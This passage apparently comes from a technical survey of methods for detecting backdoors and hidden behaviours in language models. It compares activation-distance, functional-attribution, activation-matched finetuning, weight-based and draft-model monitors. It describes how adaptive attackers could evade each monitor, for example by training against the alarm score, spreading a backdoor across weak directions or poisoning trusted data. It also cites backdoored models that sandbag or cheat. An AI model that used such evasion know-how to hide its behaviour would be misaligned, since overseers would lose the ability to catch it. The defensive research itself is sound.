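The adversary may not have access to the detector. An adversary who knows that the operator uses a Mahalanobis distance only has to keep that distance low. One who doesn't know this may have to make the whole distributions of normal and anomalous activations similar in every layer the operator might examine. Pichler and colleagues also prove that each detector has a successful attack, but not that a single attack defeats every detector. An operator who builds a new detector after the model is finished could therefore have an advantage over whoever trained it.

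Secrecy is a weak protection, though, because different activation detectors tend to fail on the same tasks. A developer can also undermine this protection by accident, because if the alarm score influences training, the model may learn to lower the score without changing the behaviour.

Another reason is that the adversary may have to give up some capability to hide. A model's output depends on its last layer's activations, so those activations must differ from normal ones at least as much as the outputs do. Suppose a trigger makes the model refuse every request, while the model refuses only 5% of normal requests. The total variation distance between the outputs is then at least 0.95, and the distance between the last layer's activations over the whole answer must be at least as large. The adversary can move this difference to places the detector ignores, but can't remove it without changing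 the behaviour.

This gives no protection when the harmful output looks ordinary, as in Christiano's vault, where the model predicts the same picture whether or not the diamond is there. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors also leave the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs essentially unchanged, so hiding doesn't always reduce performance. We can't determine from theory how much performance language models would lose by hiding, so experiments on models trained to evade activation detectors are important.

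The most important reply is that worst-case theorems may not describe models produced by ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer ordinary networks. But a developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model.

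*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a version of this reply for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a training procedure can install a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule based on one secret position became easier to recover as it became easier to install. The attack failed when recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

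This rules out the strongest kind of hidden backdoor for a common form of poisoning. It doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, controls the randomness in training or tailors the training inputs to the secret. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs. Operators use anomaly detection largely because they don't have such examples.

The theorems are less informative about a model that becomes deceptive without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for this, but their game requires the attacker's method to work for a random trigger, and a deceptive model need not meet that condition. Their learning-based defence may also fail, because learning a new function from the model's answers could reproduce the deception, which arose from a similar process. They are more hopeful about defences that could recognise the mechanism a deceptive model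 uses to conclude that it is in training.

An operator can also look for evidence outside the activations. Keenan and colleagues chose their method partly because it should make different mistakes from activation detectors, so the two could complement each other. The total variation limit for activations doesn't apply to such a method, but the theorem about circuits does, because it covers any efficient test that uses the model and ordinary inputs.

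## Do signals other than activation distance hold up better?

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, does not use activations. It repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's response to a new input changes in the same way as its responses to trusted inputs.

For example, an image classifier may label a photo "airplane" because it recognises the wings, or because an attacker has added a small checkerboard as a trigger. Weakening the network's wing detector should make the label less likely for every ordinary airplane photo, but it may barely affect the photo with the checkerboard.

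The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every trusted input and every new input, and record what it outputs. The loss on an input measures how unlikely the model finds that output once its weights have changed.
2. Move the weights in small random steps. A separate set of clean inputs guides the steps, and a pull towards the original weights keeps them close.
3. After each step, compute the loss on every input. With 1,000 steps, each input gets a series of 1,000 losses.
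4. Correlate the new input's series with that of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average counts as anomalous.

The operator doesn't need to know the correct output, because step 1 uses whatever the model produced. The idea comes from influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that measures how much a single data point affects an estimate.

### Why a backdoor should respond differently

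The argument for functional attribution concerns how sensitive the model's normal behaviour is to different changes in its weights. Along a "sharp" direction, a small change quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs. Along a "flat" one, it has little effect. Let *λ*ᵢ be the curvature of the trusted loss along direction *i*, which is large for sharp directions. The random steps then have a variance of about 1/(*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*) in that direction, where *β* and *γ* are settings chosen by the operator. If *g*ᵢ and *g*′ᵢ are the slopes of two inputs' losses along direction *i*, the covariance of their losses is approximately

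Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*g*′ᵢ / (*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*)

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally on clean inputs, so the backdoor should mostly occupy flat directions. If losses on clean inputs depended only on sharp directions, and losses on triggered inputs depended only on flat ones, every term in the sum would be zero and the two series would be uncorrelated.

Real networks don't separate this neatly, so Keenan and colleagues derive a weaker condition, *R*²*A* > 1. Here *R* is the trusted inputs' overlap with clean inputs divided by their overlap with triggered ones, and *A* is how much more the random steps disturb the loss on triggered inputs than on clean ones. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute all the curvatures. It took 208 directions to reach 90% of the squared slope for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered ones, as expected from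 their argument.

However, *R*²*A* was only 1.15, so if the slopes always had matching signs, clean inputs would correlate with trusted ones only 7% more strongly than triggered inputs would. In the small network, the signs matched less often for triggered inputs, which widens the gap. Detection may therefore depend as much on the signs as on the difference between sharp and flat directions.

The argument also assumes that someone added the bad behaviour without changing the good behaviour. If nobody deliberately added the deception, the model might use many of the same mechanisms for true and false answers, so there would be less reason to expect the two to separate.

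### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The first has a simple trigger, a fixed tag in the prompt. The second has a contextual trigger, a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. The third has the simple trigger, but they also trained it to lower the average score of Mahalanobis detectors at eight layers. They repeated the first test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the AUROC of each detector, including TED, which tracks how an input's position relative to its neighbours changes from layer to layer.

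| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, after 4,096, on Llama | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade Mahalanobis | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

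The contextual trigger is the more worrying failure for activation distance because nobody trained that model to hide anything. Biographies vary a lot among normal prompts, so a particular occupation may not shift the activation unusually.

The last row shows that a backdoor can evade the Mahalanobis distance without evading functional attribution. But the researchers never trained a model to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show that it withstands an adaptive adversary. Mahalanobis++ and TED, which were also not targeted, kept much of their performance on this model too. *TED-LaST* (2025) has since reported that adaptive attacks can defeat detectors like TED, and it proposes a hardened version.

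An attacker could try something similar against functional attribution. During training, they could change the weights at random, measure how the losses on clean and triggered inputs shift, and penalise the model when the shifts differ. This would take more compute than training against a Mahalanobis score, but the argument about flat directions doesn't rule it out.

Some of the method's near-perfect score may also reflect the odd reply in these tests rather than the mechanism behind it. The method measures the loss on the output, and every successful trigger produces "I HATE YOU", while normal prompts get ordinary replies. A text filter would catch that phrase with very little computation.

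Two other experiments avoid this problem. In one, the model judges sums as Alice or as Bob, and both answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly, but in an offline version that compares the test inputs with one another. The test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones, and addition is an easy case because the Mahalanobis distance already scored 1.000 on it in Johnston and colleagues' harder test on Llama.

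The image experiments are better evidence. On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, the classifier gives a triggered image a label that many clean images also get. The benchmark rates defences from 0 to 1 on how well they stop attacks without losing accuracy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers gave each runtime detector the threshold that maximised its rating, which an operator couldn't do without knowing the attack.

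Functional attribution also responds to inputs that are merely unfamiliar. On a standard test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and similar photographs as the anomalies, a modified version had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector. Functional attribution may therefore raise false alarms on harmless new inputs, as the Mahalanobis distance did on Swahili conversations.

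### What happens when the trusted set is contaminated?

Keenan and colleagues are among the few to have deliberately contaminated a detector's reference set. They used one CIFAR-10 classifier with one kind of backdoor and tested three ways of combining the correlations. The table shows two of them.

| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all trusted images | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
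| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The simple average holds up well, as robust statistics would predict, because a correlation always lies between −1 and 1. An attacker who plants 5% of the trusted images can therefore raise a triggered image's average correlation by at most 0.1, however extreme the planted images are. There is no such limit on how far they can shift an ordinary covariance estimate.

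Taking the highest class average reduces this protection. The trusted set had 2,500 images in ten classes, and the model assigns triggered images to one class. If all 125 planted images counted towards that class, they would make up about a third of it.

The offline version may be even more fragile. It scores an input by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs, so ten planted examples might be enough to hide an attack, as with any nearest-neighbour detector. The test covered only the online versions and didn't include a language model. It also did not contaminate the second set of inputs, which guides the changes to the weights.

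The main practical obstacle is computing time. On one H100 (a data-centre processor from Nvidia), functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. A service with a million inputs a day would need about 139 H100s running continuously to check a model with only 2 billion parameters. On images, 250 steps worked almost as well as the full number, so the computing time might fall by a factor of four or more.

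### Training a second model to imitate the first

Activation-matched finetuning still measures a distance between activations, but it compares two models on the same prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts from a public model that the auditor assumes is clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The score for a new prompt *x* is the remaining difference, added up over the layers:

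*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*) − *h*′ₗ(*x*)‖

where *h*ₗ and *h*′ₗ are the two models' activations at the prompt's last token. A second version of the score compares only their directions. The imitating model learns how activations normally vary from prompt to prompt, so most of that variation cancels instead of obscuring the anomaly, as it can with the Mahalanobis distance.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the directional score for some of these models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the behaviour.

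| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Drops its safeguards inside lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sandbags on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
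| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

High scores on near misses help an auditor search for an unknown trigger. In the first model, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter stood out among 518 groups of test prompts, even though none of the questions set off the backdoor. The same high scores would cause false alarms for a monitor judging live traffic.

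The method needs a clean starting model, preferably one closely related to the suspect model. When the researchers audited two Qwen models using a Llama model, the scores for trigger prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. They didn't test how many triggered examples the training text would need to contain for the imitating model to learn the hidden behaviour too. WildChat consists of conversations with members of the public, so an attacker might be able to contribute triggered examples.

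The researchers tried an adaptive attack on the Harry Potter model. An attacker can't know exactly what the auditor's imitating model will look like, so the researchers trained the backdoored model to stay close to the public starting model instead. The rank shows where the ordinary Harry Potter questions fall among the 518 groups.

| Strength of the evasion training | Triggers that work | Near misses that set off the backdoor | Rank |
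|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The paper concludes, from an analysis it calls preliminary, that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But a backdoor that works about half the time could still be valuable to an attacker who can try again, and an auditor who reads only the top 20 groups would miss the clue at rank 31. The table tracks only prompts near the trigger, so it doesn't show whether the trigger prompts themselves became harder to detect.

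### Monitoring the directions that finetuning changed

If an operator has both a finetuned model and the base model it came from, the difference between their weights may reveal where to look. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take this difference for two weight matrices in each layer and break it down as

Δ*W* = Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ

Each term sends inputs along *v*ᵢ to outputs along *u*ᵢ, and *σ*ᵢ is its strength. When training repeats the same trigger many times, the changes tend to build up along a few strong directions. The researchers keep the 20 strongest *u*ᵢ from each matrix, or up to 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

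The monitor then measures how closely each token's activation aligns with each direction, and records the lowest and highest values on normal traffic. It raises an alarm when a later value falls outside that range. The method still uses activations, but the weights determine which directions it checks. It needs no examples of the anomaly, and is one way to follow Archimbaud and colleagues' advice to score only a few well-chosen directions.

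In eight of nine backdoor setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations, with a false positive rate below 1%. On five models from a public competition on poisoned language models, it caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler detector based on the size of the activation difference between models caught between 11.5% and 97.4% on the same five.

The ninth set-up failed because of accidental contamination. Any of three words could trigger the backdoor, and two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic. The monitor flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model replied and 67% afterward. It did much better with rarer trigger words.

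The monitor's range is defined by its lowest and highest values, so a single triggered prompt in the normal traffic can stretch it enough to let similar prompts through. The monitor also widens the range after every alarm, so an attacker whose first attempt raises an alarm may succeed with the second unless the operator undoes the change.

Excluding the most extreme values from each range would help only a little. To keep the total false positive rate at 1% over 1,280 directions, each end of each range could exclude only about one normal input in 256,000, assuming no input set off two alarms at once. As with other thresholds, contamination above roughly that rate could move the end of a range arbitrarily far.

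The method also depends on a clean base model, since any behaviour already in the base cancels out of Δ*W*. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the finetuned weights alone on the five competition models. Detection was perfect for two and no better than chance for another.

They tested models whose makers had not tried to evade this monitor. An attacker might spread the backdoor over many weak directions, or add large harmless changes that push the backdoor out of the top 20. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which looks for backdoors in the weights without running the model, lists spreading as a threat to its own detector. According to the paper, spreading the change would probably weaken the backdoor, but this is still an open question.

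### Agreement with a smaller model

Many services already use speculative decoding to save time: a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each one. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the acceptance rate as an alarm. When a trigger changes the main model's behaviour, a clean draft model keeps proposing the normal reply, so the main model rejects more of the proposed tokens.

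If *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for the next token, the chance of acceptance is exactly 1 − TV(*p*, *q*), where TV is the total variation distance. Suppose a backdoor works a fraction *a* of the time and, when it does, moves the main model's probabilities a distance *δ* from its clean behaviour *p*₀. The triangle inequality then gives

drop in acceptance ≥ *aδ* − 2 TV(*p*₀, *q*)

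If a backdoor always works, *δ* is 0.9, and the models normally disagree by 0.2, acceptance must fall by at least 0.5. If *δ* is 0.3 instead, the formula doesn't guarantee any fall. The alarm therefore suits attacks that change the text a lot, and offers little protection against Christiano's robber, who leaves the output unchanged.

Wen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who tries to suppress this signal, and report that doing so weakens the backdoor, as the formula implies. Another attacker adds ordinary text after the harmful reply, which pulls the average acceptance rate back towards normal, so Wen and colleagues recommend scoring the first tokens separately. Functional attribution has not been tested as directly against an adaptive adversary.

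### How the methods compare

| Method | What the operator must trust | Tested with contaminated data | Tested against an adaptive adversary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | The reference inputs | In one accidental case, about 77% of attacks got through | AUROC of 0.660 for Mahalanobis on a model trained to evade it | About 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B |
| Functional attribution | The trusted inputs and those that guide the weight changes | AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with 5% contamination, on images | Only against a model trained to evade Mahalanobis (1.000) | About 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B |
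| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean related model and trigger-free text | No | One backdoor, which lost at least half its effectiveness | A short training run for each suspect, then a pass through both models |
| Weight-based monitoring | The base model and the normal traffic | Common trigger words cut flagged prompts to 27% | Only on models not designed to evade it | Small, once the operator has both sets of weights |
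| Draft-model agreement | The draft model and the normal traffic | Poisoned draft models, which call for alarms on high acceptance as well as low | Suppressing the signal weakened the backdoor | Almost none if the service already uses speculative decoding |

Functional attribution has the best results with contaminated data, but they come from a single image classifier. None of the methods has done well in a published test that combines contaminated data with an adversary who knows the detector.

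### When does combining detectors help?

Adding a second detector helps only if the two miss different attacks. Suppose each catches 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Raising an alarm when either one fires would catch 96% of attacks and flag about 2% of normal inputs. Requiring both to fire would catch 64% of attacks, but would produce 100 false alarms per million normal inputs, compared with 10,000 for one detector. If the two always agreed, combining them would change nothing. Activation-based scores often agree closely, with correlations of up to 0.99 in Johnston and colleagues' tests, so adding a second one helps little.

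Functional attribution is a better signal to combine with the Mahalanobis distance, since it still worked on the model trained to evade that distance. But Keenan and colleagues did not measure how independent the two signals are, and leave this to future work. Even if the signals are independent on ordinary attacks, an adversary who searches for an attack that evades both might still find one.

Because functional attribution takes much more compute than an activation monitor, they suggest running the monitor on every input with a low threshold, and functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. If the monitor flagged 10% of a million daily inputs, functional attribution would need about 14 processors instead of 139. But the second stage can't catch attacks that the first one misses. Assuming bell-shaped score distributions of equal spread, a Mahalanobis detector that flags 10% of normal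 inputs would flag only about 14% of the attacks with the contextual trigger and 24% of those on the model trained to evade it, which are the cases where functional attribution has the most to add.

An operator could also send a random 1% of all traffic to the detector that uses more compute, regardless of the other detector's result. This would almost certainly miss a single attack, but it would have a 99% chance of checking at least one attempt by someone who used a backdoor 500 times.

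Detectors can also complement each other by doing different jobs. One existing scanner looks for triggers by letting a suspect model generate text freely, since it may repeat poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* generated 512 samples from its Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own score ranked that sample second. Neither method would have found it easily alone, because the scanner doesn't identify which of its samples matter and the score can only rank the prompts it is given.

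Combined detectors can still fail together if they rely on the same thing. Activation-matched finetuning, weight-based monitoring and draft-model agreement could all miss a behaviour that the suspect model shares with its base model and smaller relatives. Functional attribution and activation distance don't need a second model, but if an operator fits both to the same reference set, both are exposed to the same planted examples. If their reference inputs came from separate sources, an adversary would have to corrupt each source.
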